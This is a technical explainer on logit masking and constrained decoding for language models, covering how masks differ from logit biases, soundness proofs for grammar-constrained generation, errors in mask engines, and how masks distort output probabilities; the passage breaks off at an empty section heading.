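# Logit masking and constrained decoding as hard controls on language model outputs, and why they mostly require hosting the model oneself

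## How a language model picks a token, and where a mask intervenes

Logit masking controls what a language model writes by making some continuations impossible to pick. At each step, the model scores every token, or unit of text, in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of software called the sampler uses those scores to pick one. A mask lists which tokens the sampler may pick at that step. When a program works out the mask from a formal rule, such as "the output must be a JSON object with these fields" (JSON is a common text format for passing data between programs), the technique is called constrained decoding, also known as structured decoding or guided decoding.

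Developers use masks mostly to get output that other programs can read without errors. Masks are also useful for restraining a model because they can reduce the chance of a chosen token to zero, while most other methods only make unwanted output less likely. However, a mask works inside the program that runs the model, and customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot add code to that program.

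### The generation loop

The units of text are tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, single characters. Each model has a fixed set of them, its vocabulary, which for GPT-2 (OpenAI's model of 2019) holds 50,257 entries. Given the tokens so far, the neural network returns one number per entry, the logit. A logit can be any real number, and only the differences between logits matter. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

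$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and one above 1 narrows them. The sampler then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding instead takes the token with the highest logit.

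Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, write out this loop with and without a mask. With the mask it runs as follows:

1. The network reads the prompt and everything written so far, and returns a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. A mask engine reads the text written so far and works out which tokens the rule allows next.
3. The software sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity.
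4. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampler draws a token.
5. The software appends the token to the text. If it is the special token that marks the end, or the text has reached a length limit, the loop stops; otherwise it returns to step 1.

Without steps 2 and 3, the process is ordinary generation. The network's parameters and the prompt are the same with or without those steps, a point that *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) also makes.

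The mask has to change as the text grows. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of five tokens, "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1", and a rule that permits only decimal numbers. At the start, the mask forbids only "A". If the sampler picks ".2", the number already has a decimal point, so the next mask allows only "42" and "1". If it picks "1" instead, "." and ".2" remain allowed.

The end token is an entry in the vocabulary like any other, so a mask can forbid stopping while a bracket is still open, or force it by forbidding every other token. A mask cannot extend the length limit, so if generation reaches that limit partway through a JSON object, the output is incomplete.

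### Four tokens, with and without a mask

Suppose a program needs a yes-or-no answer from a model whose vocabulary has four tokens. The logits are 3 for "maybe", 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0 for "{". At temperature 1, softmax exponentiates the logits to get $e^3 \approx 20.1$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$, $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and $e^0 = 1$, then divides each by their sum, 31.2. The resulting probabilities are about 64% for "maybe", 24% for "yes", 9% for "no" and 3% for "{".

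Now a mask allows only "yes" and "no". XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding*, a guide to one of the common mask engines, explains that the mask is a row of zeros and ones, one for each token in the vocabulary, marking which tokens are forbidden, and that the engine sets the logits of those tokens to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the two forbidden tokens add nothing to the sum, which shrinks to 10.1. Dividing by this smaller total, called renormalization, gives "yes" 7.4/10.1, or 73%, and "no" 27%. "Yes" remains 2.7 times as likely as "no", as it was before the mask.

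Code that sets a token's logit to zero does not forbid that token. In the "{" row, the logit is 0 and the probability is still 3%. Willard and Louf write the mask as a multiplication by 0 or 1, which works on probabilities. The equivalent of multiplying a probability by 0 is setting the logit to minus infinity.

A gentler intervention is a logit bias, a finite number added to a token's logit. Put a bias of -10 on "maybe" and "{" in place of minus infinity, and the result looks almost the same:

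| Token | Logit | No control | Mask | Bias of -10 | Bias of -10, if the logit of "maybe" is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "maybe" | 3 | 64% | 0 | 0.009% | 99.95% |
| "yes" | 2 | 24% | 73% | 73% | 0.03% |
| "no" | 1 | 9% | 27% | 27% | 0.01% |
| "{" | 0 | 3% | 0 | 0.0004% | under 0.000001% |

With the bias, "maybe" turns up about once in 11,000 draws, so a service that asks the question a million times a day would get it about 90 times a day. A bias of -10 divides a token's odds relative to the unbiased tokens by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, whatever those odds were. The last column shows a worse case, in which a prompt pushes the logit of "maybe" to 20. The bias brings it down to 10, still far above "yes" at 2, and the model picks "maybe" in nearly every draw. The mask still gives 73% and 27%, because it discards the logit of "maybe" whatever its size.

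This is the difference between a hard control, which makes an output impossible, and a soft one, which makes it less likely. A large enough bias is hard to tell from a mask in everyday use, because a bias of -100 multiplies a token's odds by around $10^{-44}$. But the bias works only if the token's logit doesn't rise high enough to offset it, and an attacker who writes the prompt has some influence over that.

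### The order of operations

Real samplers do more than apply softmax and draw a token, and the order of the steps matters. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server (software that runs a model for many requests at once), lists its steps in order. If a request includes a list of permitted tokens, vLLM first sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity. It then excludes banned words, adds any logit bias, and applies penalties for repetition. After that it applies temperature, filters out unlikely tokens, and draws a token from those that remain.

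Temperature therefore acts on logits that already contain the bias, and a temperature above 1 weakens it. At a temperature of 2, the bias of -10 becomes -5, and "maybe" in the example rises from one draw in 11,000 to about one in 146. A mask of minus infinity is not weakened, because dividing it by 2 still gives minus infinity.

The filters near the end are also a kind of mask. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. But they choose which tokens to keep by the model's own ranking, so they can't guarantee that any particular text is excluded. With top-p at 0.99, the filter removes the biased "maybe", which has a probability of 0.009%. If the logit for "maybe" is 20, the same filter keeps it and removes "yes" and "no".

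By default, vLLM computes the logprobs it reports (logarithms of token probabilities) from the raw logits, before any of these steps. A banned token can therefore have the highest reported logprob even though the sampler could never have picked it.

### What a hard control is hard about

A mask enforces a written rule, which may not capture what the person who wrote it wanted. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested a banned-word list on GPT-2 by setting the probability of every word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero. Without the ban, 48% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, as scored by an automatic classifier. The ban reduced this only to 43%, since a model can write offensive text without the listed words. A soft control, which raised the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text, did slightly better at 39%.

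Masks can't ensure factual accuracy either. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth. Without constraints, it gave a rambling answer about 1895 and a place near Paris. When restricted to "19" followed by two digits, it answered 1952, which has the right format but is wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats constrained generation as a control on form that needs separate checks on content.

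### Prompts, training, filters and retries

Prompting is the simplest alternative. The developer asks for JSON and perhaps shows an example. This changes the input and therefore the logits, often by a lot, but every logit stays finite, so every token remains possible. Prompts also work well with masks, and XGrammar recommends describing the format in the prompt even when a mask enforces it, so that the model already assigns higher probabilities to the permitted tokens before the mask is applied.

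Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired output, changes the network's parameters, but the logits are still finite. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports results on the company's own benchmark of complicated JSON schemas (descriptions of the fields and types an object must have). An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored under 40%. A newer model trained on such schemas scored 93%, and 100% when a mask was added. Current models presumably do better than 93% without a mask, but training never makes the remaining failures impossible. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, therefore group fine-tuning with prompting and reweighting, because all three change probabilities, while a mask removes continuations.

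An output filter inspects the finished text, so it limits what the recipient can see without changing what the model can emit. If the check is exact, that limit is as firm as a mask's, but a filter can only reject text. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) measured the effect of checking late. A model translated questions into SQL, the language of database queries, using beam search, which keeps several candidate texts going at once. Checking candidates at every token helped much more than checking them only when they were complete, and the gap began to close only when the number of candidates was large. Earlier systems that filtered finished queries had needed between 16 and 100 candidates for good results, whereas the gains from PICARD's token-by-token checks levelled off above four.

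Retrying runs a filter in a loop, generating an output, checking it, and starting again if it fails. If a model passes 93% of the time and its failures are independent, three attempts all fail about once in 2,900 cases, which is good enough for many purposes. But the failures may not be independent. Zhang and colleagues asked a frontier model for code in TileLang, a little-used language for programming graphics chips, and in every sample it wrote T.Buffer, a name from a neighbouring language, instead of TileLang's T.Tensor. Retrying can't fix an error that the model makes every time. The large practical advantage of filters and retries is that they need no access to logits, so a customer of any model can use them.

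### From banned words to a standard feature

The simplest masks ban a list of words. Early research also worked on the opposite problem of forcing given words into the output, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) traces under the name lexically constrained decoding. In 2021 PICARD used masks to enforce grammar. It parsed each SQL query as the model wrote it and gave a score of minus infinity to tokens that broke the query, which cut one model's share of unusable queries from 12% to 2%. In the remaining 2%, the search ended with no valid query, which could happen because PICARD considered only the few most probable tokens at each step. In 2023 Willard and Louf published Outlines, a library that prepares most of the masks before generation starts to avoid checking the entire vocabulary at every step. Other open-source tools, including jsonformer and the grammar feature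 of llama.cpp, gave similar guarantees for downloadable models. OpenAI's JSON modes did not yet guarantee valid output. In *OpenAI*, a weblog note of August 2024, the developer Simon Willison recalled that they usually returned valid JSON but sometimes failed. OpenAI added masks that month and credited Outlines and several other open-source libraries. Inference servers also adopted the technique. vLLM supported Outlines first and later made XGrammar its default, and NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* documents an interface in the company's Dynamo server that lets users change the logits at every step with their own code.

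### Open-weight and self-hosted

Who can write a mask depends on two properties of a deployment that people often confuse. A model is open-weight if anyone with the necessary hardware can download its parameters and run it. It is self-hosted if the party that wants the constraint also runs the inference server and can change its code. A party that rents the machine from a cloud company is still self-hosting, since it controls the software.

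Open weights and self-hosting can occur separately. Many companies run open-weight models and sell access to them over the internet, and their customers can set only the options the company offers. OpenAI self-hosts its closed models, which is how its engineers could add masks to them in 2024. Steps 2 and 3 of the loop require control of the server, and open weights matter because outsiders usually need them to get that control.

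*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a method that works with any model that generates token by token and any way of sampling from it, provided that the user can access the full distribution over the vocabulary at each step. Services such as OpenAI's did not provide that distribution, so the method could not run on them. A year later, OpenAI introduced a mask on its own servers. Customers could control the mask by supplying a JSON schema from the subset that the company supports.

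## What is proved about masks: which outputs become impossible

A mask gives the same guarantee whether a company runs it for its customers or a user runs it on their own server. The guarantee comes from a short proof about which partial texts can still be extended into permitted ones.

### Completable texts and admissible tokens

A formal language is a precisely defined set of strings. The set that holds only "approve" and "deny" is a formal language with two members. The set of all JSON objects that fit a given schema is another, usually with infinitely many. Write $L$ for the language that a rule permits. A text is completable if adding more characters, or none, can turn it into a member of $L$. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the set of completable texts as

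$$\mathrm{Pref}(L) = \{\,u : uv \in L \text{ for some string } v\,\}$$

For "approve" and "deny", this set has twelve members: the empty text, the seven beginnings of "approve" (from "a" to the whole word), and the four beginnings of "deny".

A token is admissible if the text is still completable after the sampler appends it. The end token has a stricter condition, because the text so far must already be a member of $L$. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, state both conditions in bytes, the units in which computers store text, since a token need not contain whole characters. If $u$ is the text so far and $b(t)$ the bytes of token $t$, the mask entry for $t$ is

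$$M[t] = 1 \iff \begin{cases} u\,b(t) \in \mathrm{Pref}(L) & \text{if } t \text{ is an ordinary token} \\ u \in L & \text{if } t \text{ is an end token} \end{cases}$$

### The soundness theorem

Alpay and Senturk prove that if the sampler picks only admissible tokens, every output that finishes with the end token is a member of $L$. The argument runs as follows:

1. At the start the text is empty. The empty text is completable as long as $L$ has at least one member.
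2. Suppose the text is completable at some step. The mask gives every inadmissible token probability zero, so if the sampler picks an ordinary token, the longer text is completable too.
3. By repetition, the text is completable after every step.
4. The end token has a nonzero probability only when the text is already in $L$. If the sampler picks it, the finished output is in $L$.

Step 4 is enough to prove the conclusion. The earlier steps ensure that the model can always still reach a valid ending. Without them, the model could write something that no continuation would make valid, and the mask would then never let it stop. The earlier steps also guarantee that if a program reads the text while the model is still writing, what it reads is the beginning of a permitted output.

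The proof doesn't depend on the size of any logit, so it holds for every prompt. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves a similar result for a method that also steers the model with estimates of how likely each continuation is to satisfy the rule. Even with bad estimates, the method can't produce a forbidden output as long as at least one token has a nonzero probability at every step.

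### A rule that permits only "approve" or "deny"

Take a model with eight ordinary tokens, "approve", "app", "rove", "apply", "deny", "den", "y" and "ied", plus the end token. An exact engine produces these masks:

| Text so far | Admissible ordinary tokens | End token |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | "approve", "app", "deny", "den" | inadmissible |
| "app" | "rove" | inadmissible |
| "den" | "y" | inadmissible |
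| "approve" | none | admissible |
| "deny" | none | admissible |

At the start, the mask forbids "apply" because neither permitted word begins with "appl". After "den", it forbids "ied", which would give "denied". The model can produce four token sequences, which spell only the two permitted words. Real vocabularies contain variants such as "Deny" and " deny" with a leading space, which the mask treats as different strings and forbids unless the rule lists them.

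Now suppose the model is answering a request for a refund and would have written "apply again next month". Its favourite token is "apply" and its second choice is "app". The mask removes "apply", the sampler picks "app", and the next mask leaves only "rove". The output is "approve". The theorem holds, and the customer gets a refund that the model was not going to grant. (How masks change the odds among permitted outputs is the subject of the next section.)

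### What the proof assumes

The engine has to compute the admissible set exactly, which includes looking ahead for dead ends. If a schema has an optional field whose list of permitted values is empty by mistake, an engine that only compares the next characters with the schema lets the model write the field's name, after which no value can follow. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) avoids this by requiring a "trim" automaton. An automaton is a simple machine that reads text and moves between states. It is trim if every state it can reach has some path to a valid ending. In the example, a trim automaton forbids the field's name.

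The engine also has to treat tokens as bytes. The letter "é" takes two bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding, and a tokenizer may put them in separate tokens. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces some wrong rejections in its tests to a component that assumed each character sat inside one token.

The software must apply the mask at every step. If it skips the mask after "den", the sampler can pick "ied", and no string in the language starts with "denied". The sampler can also pick the end token and return "den".

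Finally, the engine must be able to tell whether an unfinished text can be completed to satisfy the rules. For some rules, this is much harder than checking a finished text.

### Engines that admit too much or block too much

*JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark of engines on JSON schemas, calls an engine under-constrained if it lets invalid objects through and over-constrained if it blocks valid ones. Only under-constraint breaks the theorem, because an over-constrained engine enforces a smaller language than the user asked for, so its finished outputs are still valid. Over-constraint can still cause harm. For example, if a schema allows only "approve" or "deny" and the engine wrongly blocks "deny", the model can only approve requests.

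Both errors occur in practice. In that benchmark's test suite, the four engines were over-constrained in 5 to 18 categories and under-constrained in 1 to 38. The Guidance engine was under-constrained in the fewest.

Li and colleagues tested five engines on samples of Java, Go, SQL and JSON, using the vocabularies of three model families. Most pass rates were above 99%. One engine, Formatron, passed only about 67% of the SQL samples because it rejected queries that gave a column a second name. Another, LLGuidance, passed every Java sample with two of the vocabularies but only 94% with the third, so a good result with one model may not carry over to another. Only the JSON set included invalid samples. The Java, Go and SQL samples were all valid, and a sample passed if the engine did not reject it, so a high score in those languages shows that an engine rarely blocks valid code but not whether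 it blocks invalid code.

Some engines let invalid tokens through by design. SynCode, for example, saves work by checking at most the first two grammar symbols in each token. Errors can also come from the grammar. Li and colleagues found that the SQL grammar distributed with SynCode had no NOT operator in its conditions, so even an exact engine would have blocked valid queries that use NOT.

A check at the end can make up for a mask that allows some invalid outputs. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that enforces rules about what program code means as well as its grammar. Its algorithm tests each finished text against the full rule before returning it, so every output it returns is valid even if the earlier checks allowed too much. The mask reduces wasted attempts, but the search may still have to back up and try again, or return nothing.

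These papers define "sound" differently. For Nagy and colleagues, a sound checker accepts only completable texts, and a complete one accepts all of them. Zhang and colleagues call completeness "non-blocking", and *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) calls it "coverage". But in *Prompting Is Programming* (2022), which describes the query language LMQL, a sound mask never blocks a valid token but may admit invalid ones, so an engine that is sound in this sense could still produce forbidden output.

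### Outputs that never finish

The theorem applies only to outputs that end, and it doesn't guarantee that generation will end. If a schema permits a text field of any length, the mask always allows another character, so a model can keep writing until it hits the length limit.

Asadulaev shows how to close this gap for rules that a finite-state automaton can check, which includes JSON schemas that don't refer to themselves. Before generation, the engine computes the fewest tokens needed to reach a valid ending from each state. During generation, it forbids any token after which no valid ending fits in the remaining budget. With a limit of one token, the "approve"/"deny" engine would forbid "app" and "den" and allow the two whole words. Asadulaev proves that this is the least restrictive mask that guarantees a valid output within the limit, because allowing any further token would let some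 model produce an invalid output. If even the shortest valid output exceeds the limit, the engine can report that before generation starts.

Asadulaev tested the budget rule with a small model on one laptop. Under tight token limits, 3 of 90 JSON outputs were valid without the rule, and all 90 were valid with it. For schemas that refer to themselves, which the theorem does not directly cover, the count rose from 2 to 54 of 61. The outputs lost content as the limit shrank. At 48 tokens, a description of an event listed a single attendee named "Dr.". At 32 tokens, the venue, city and list of attendees were all empty.

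### Steps with no admissible token

Without "rove" in the toy vocabulary, "app" becomes a dead end because no token continues it, even though the text can still be completed in characters. Vocabularies that include every byte as a token don't have this problem, because the model can always spell out the rest. Asadulaev's engine relies on this when it blocks a few tokens that are awkward to check, since smaller tokens can still spell every permitted string.

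Dead ends can arise in other ways. A filter that runs before the mask may keep only tokens that the mask then forbids, which is how PICARD's searches could fail. A list of banned words may exclude the only token that the grammar permits. When every logit is minus infinity, softmax divides zero by zero, so there is no distribution to sample from. Asadulaev's engine then stops with an error. Software that removes the mask and continues loses the guarantee.

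### Valid but wrong

An output in $L$ can still be false. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models reached 100% schema validity with masks, compared with 79% to 100% without them. Failures to follow the instruction, such as omitting a call that the task required, persisted despite the masks. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema". A harmful sentence in a free-text field is also valid if the schema accepts any text there.

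### Which properties a mask can enforce on unfinished text

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), a paper on software monitors, defines a safety property as one that rules out some bad event, and a liveness property as one that requires some good event. Any unfinished sequence can still go on to satisfy a liveness property.

"The output contains no digits" is a safety property. Later text can't remove a digit, so the mask forbids every token that contains one. "The output contains the phrase 'right to appeal'" is a liveness property. Any unfinished text can still be continued to include the phrase, so the mask allows every ordinary token and withholds only the end token until the phrase appears. The model may never produce the phrase unless a budget rule forces it near the length limit.

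Harm fits the first pattern if it is defined as in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which treats a harmful response as one that stays harmful whatever follows. On that definition, every beginning of a harmless text is itself harmless, so an engine would only have to judge the text with each candidate token added, without looking ahead. But there is no exact test for harm. The paper assumes a labeller, such as a fine-tuned language model or human moderators. A mask built on a labeller would guarantee only that the labeller had passed the output, which it might have done by mistake.

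Other rules do need lookahead. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a sum of odd integers with an even total. After "1+2", their engine forbids "+", because that would leave 2 as a finished even number. It allows another "2", because the text can still become "1+221". In this example, the engine can decide every case.

Type checking, which tests whether a program combines compatible kinds of data, is harder. Adding a number to a piece of text may be an error in a finished program, but the unfinished line "1 + myString" can still become "1 + myString.length", which adds two numbers. Nagy and colleagues point out that even when a rule is easy to check on finished programs, it can be undecidable whether an unfinished program can be completed to satisfy it, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. For the type rules they enforce, no checker can accept all completable programs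 and reject all others. Their checker therefore errs towards accepting, and the finished program must still pass a final check. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) likewise notes that for languages with complex type systems, a mask must either let some invalid programs through or block some valid ones.

Some enforceable rules are too complex for a context-free grammar (a fixed set of rewriting rules) to express. For example, Zhang and colleagues require every name in a program to refer to something declared earlier. They enforce this by rebuilding the list of permitted names whenever the model finishes a declaration. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) likewise finds the usual automata too weak for rules that depend on context.

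They also prove that switching among a finite number of lists prepared in advance could not work. Programs can declare infinitely many different sets of names, so two different sets would have to share a list, and that list would allow an undeclared name or block a declared one. Their method does not check whether a value is correct or whether the generated program will ever stop.

### Equivalent grammars give identical masks

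The same language can have many grammars. One grammar for the toy rule might list the two whole words, while another builds "approve" from "app" and "rove". Alpay and Senturk prove that grammars for the same language give identical masks after every text. A token is admissible exactly when the extended text is in $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$, and both $\mathrm{Pref}(L)$ and the condition for the end token depend only on which strings are in $L$. The token "approve" is therefore admissible at the start under both grammars, although the second doesn't contain the whole word as a unit.

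Grammars that allow the same outputs can still require different amounts of computation to produce the mask. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars for a run of a's followed by equally many b's. Their method turns one into a machine with 8 states and the other into one with 15. An engineer can therefore rewrite a grammar for speed without changing what the model may write, or how likely each output is, as long as the engine is exact. With an approximate engine, the rewrite might change the mask.

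Engineers can also use the theorem to test engines. Two exact engines given equivalent grammars and the same vocabulary must allow the same tokens, so if they differ, at least one has an error. Hua and colleagues compared their engine, which updates its state when the grammar grows during generation, with one that starts again from the beginning, and the results matched in every case they tried.

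### From the proof to a running server

The soundness proof covers every prompt, model and random draw, which testing cannot do. All 90 of Asadulaev's outputs were valid, but even if they had been independent random draws, that result would not rule out a failure rate of about 3%. An attacker would also look for prompts that fail rather than choose them at random.

But the proof covers a mathematical procedure, not the program a server runs. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem explicitly assumes that the engine's masks match the grammar. They test this assumption, including with names chosen to cause trouble, but do not prove it. The program may also enforce a different language from the one the user wrote down. Asadulaev reports that a library for converting schemas expanded a self-referring schema to three levels, then silently dropped the field that contained the next level. His own engine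 excludes anything nested more than 64 levels deep.

People who host the engine can inspect its code and compare its masks with another engine's, but a customer of a closed service can usually only validate the finished outputs. An invalid output that ended normally still means that one of the proof's conditions failed, whatever the prompt was.

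## What is proved about masks: how they change the odds among allowed outputs

Soundness determines which outputs a masked model can produce, but not how often it produces each one. Someone asking for a refund cares about how often the model outputs "approve" rather than "deny". The natural standard for these odds is the unmasked model's own probabilities. If the unmasked model writes one allowed output 15 times as often as another, a control that only removed forbidden outputs would keep that ratio, but masking one token at a time generally changes it.

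### A language with two members

Alpay and Senturk prove this with a language that contains only "a" and "ba". Their model has three tokens: "a", "b" and the end token. It begins with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a", it stops 10% of the time and otherwise writes another "a". After "b", it writes "a" 1% of the time and otherwise writes another "b". We assume that it always stops after "ba".

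Without a mask, the model writes "a" and stops with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. It writes "ba" and stops with probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. The other 93.6% of the time, its output is outside the language.

A program could run this model without a mask and resample until the output is in the language. It would return "a" in 0.06/0.064 of cases, or 94%, and "ba" in the other 6%. These are the model's probabilities conditioned on the output being allowed, and they keep the 15 to 1 ratio between "a" and "ba".

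With a mask, both "a" and "b" are admissible at the start, so the sampler picks "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. After "a", only the end token is admissible, and after "b", only "a" is. In each case, renormalization raises the probability of the one admissible token to 100%, however unlikely it was before.

| Output | No mask | Conditioning | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 6% | 94% | 60% |
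| "ba" | 0.4% | 6% | 40% |
| anything else | 93.6% | 0 | 0 |

The mask does not reduce how often the model begins with "b", even though the model without the mask would almost never reach a valid ending from there.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in a real model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, Mixtral-8x7B produced one about 90% of the time without constraints. The grammar allowed 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that begin with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model began with 0 about half the time, and from there the mask allowed only 00000.

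### The exact conditional sampler

A sampler can match conditioning exactly if it knows one more number per token. Write $h(u)$ for the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the tokens $u$, finishes with an allowed output. Alpay and Senturk show that the conditional probability of the next token $v$ is

$$p(v \mid u, \text{allowed}) = p(v \mid u)\,\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.064 at the start, 0.1 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". The first token is therefore "a" with probability 0.6 × 0.1/0.064, or about 94%, as before. An ordinary mask crudely approximates $h$ as 1 for every admissible token and 0 for every other.

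The guess does no harm at a step where all admissible tokens have the same $h$, and Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and conditioning agree at a step only in this case. They measure the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They prove that the divergence at any one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest $h$ among the admissible tokens. At the first step of the example that ratio is 10, so the bound is 2.3, while the actual divergence is 0.47. A prompt that describes the format should reduce the distortion, because a model that will almost certainly follow the format has an $h$ near 1 after every token it is likely to pick.

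Computing $h$ exactly means adding up the model's probabilities for every valid completion. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Park and colleagues, who call $h$ the "expected future grammaticality", point out that the sum doesn't break into reusable parts because the network's probabilities depend on every earlier token. The grammar alone would allow reuse, since a parser can treat all texts that leave it in the same state alike.

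### No allowed token sequence becomes less likely

Although masking distorts the odds, it never makes an allowed token sequence rarer than it was without the mask. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability that the unmasked model gives to the admissible tokens at step $t$. Renormalization divides each admissible token's probability by $Z_t$, so a finished output $y$ with $n$ tokens, counting the end token, has the masked probability

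$$q(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t} = \frac{p(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \ge p(y)$$

The inequality holds because each $Z_t$ is a sum of probabilities from one distribution and can't exceed 1. In the example, the values of $Z_t$ for "a" are 1 and 0.1, so its probability rises tenfold, from 6% to 60%. For "ba" they are 1, 0.01 and 1, so its probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.4% to 40%. Conditioning would multiply both probabilities by 15.6.

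Every correct output that the rule allows is at least as likely as it was without the mask, so a mask can lower accuracy only by excluding outputs that a grader would have counted as correct. Accuracy can't fall by more than the probability that the unmasked model gave to those outputs. A rule that requires a bare JSON object, for example, excludes answers that first work through the problem in plain text. In Park and colleagues' example, the drop from 90% to 30% must come from excluding strings that end in 1 but have the wrong length or begin with 0.

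The argument compares a masked attempt with a single unmasked attempt, using the same model, prompt and temperature, and assumes that the engine never blocks a valid token. If "a" is the correct answer, a single unmasked attempt is right 6% of the time, a masked attempt 60%, and retrying without the mask until the output is valid 94%. If "ba" is correct, the figures are 0.4%, 40% and 6%. An experiment that discards invalid unmasked outputs before computing accuracy can therefore show masking doing worse even when the rule excluded nothing correct.

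### Greedy decoding, top-p and tokenization

Greedy decoding produces one output per prompt, so there are no odds among outputs for a mask to distort. If the output without the mask is allowed, each of its tokens is admissible and the most probable at its step, so the mask changes nothing. The conclusion about accuracy therefore still holds.

When the mask does change a greedy output, the new output may be a poor one. Suppose the model in the example instead stops after "a" only 1% of the time and follows "b" with "a" half the time. Without a mask, "ba" now has probability 0.2 and "a" only 0.006. Masked greedy decoding still writes "a", because "a" is the likelier first token. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the grammar excludes "great" and "huge", the words the model rates most likely. The model picks "real" instead and produces "real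 disaster", although the grammar also allowed "major success".

Top-p truncation can break the inequality if it runs after the mask. Suppose top-p is 0.9, the allowed tokens are "yes" at 50% and "no" at 5%, and fifteen forbidden tokens have 3% each. Without a mask, the filter keeps "yes", "no" and twelve of the forbidden tokens to reach 90%. If the mask runs first, "yes" rises to 91% and reaches the threshold alone, so the filter removes "no" even though the rule allows it. Top-k does not have this problem, because removing tokens never lowers the rank of those that remain. Running top-p before the mask also preserves the inequality, measured against the filtered model, but it can leave no allowed tokens.

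The inequality applies to sequences of tokens, and several sequences can spell the same string. A model may write "approve" as one token or as "app" followed by "rove", and the probability of the string is the sum over its spellings. If the engine allows every spelling, no allowed string becomes less likely. An allowed string can become less likely if the engine blocks a few awkward tokens, as Asadulaev's does. Suppose the model writes "approve" as a single token 50% of the time and in two pieces 10% of the time, and writes "deny" 30% of the time. Blocking the single token leaves 10% for "approve" and 30% for "deny", so after rescaling, "approve" falls from 60% to 25%. Soundness still holds because both strings are still possible.

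### Learning from earlier samples

Retrying until the output is valid, known as rejection sampling, gives exactly the conditional distribution. In the {"a", "ba"} example, this takes about 16 attempts on average. For a long output in an unfamiliar format it may take millions, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the mask and correct the odds it distorts.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), replaces the mask's guess at $h$ with estimates that improve from one sample to the next:

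1. Set the estimate of $h$ to 1 for every text that can still be completed, and to 0 for every other.
2. Generate an output, multiplying each token's probability by the estimate for the text it leads to, and renormalizing.
3. Go back through the output from its end, and recompute each estimate as the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the unmasked probabilities.
4. Return to step 2 with the new estimates.

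Every output is valid, and the estimates never fall below the true $h$. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to $h$ as the number of samples grows, provided the unmasked model almost never produces endless output.

The early samples can be worse than plain masking. In the {"a", "ba"} example, suppose the first output is "a". The estimate after "a" drops to the correct 0.1, but the estimate after "b" is still 1. The probability that the next output begins with "b" is then 0.4/(0.06 + 0.4), or 87%. The correct probability is 6%, and plain masking gives 40%. The odds become exact once the sampler has produced both outputs, but most grammars allow far too many outputs for a sampler to produce them all.

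Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. ASAp came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did on most of the programming problems, but on some it had barely moved toward that distribution after 2,000 samples. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one problem ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12, while on another ASAp produced 69 and masking 363. Conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid programs, so it helps only if the model gives the correct ones higher probability than the others.

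*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains the slow convergence. ASAp can discount an error only after sampling it, so it works well when a few errors hold most of the probability and is about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) attributes the remaining distortion to the mask ASAp uses to draw each sample. Its method instead draws each sample by rejection and records known dead ends to avoid them. *AdapTrack* (2025) revises earlier choices within the same output, and reports a lower KL divergence than both masking and ASAp on all four of its datasets.

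### Running many drafts at once

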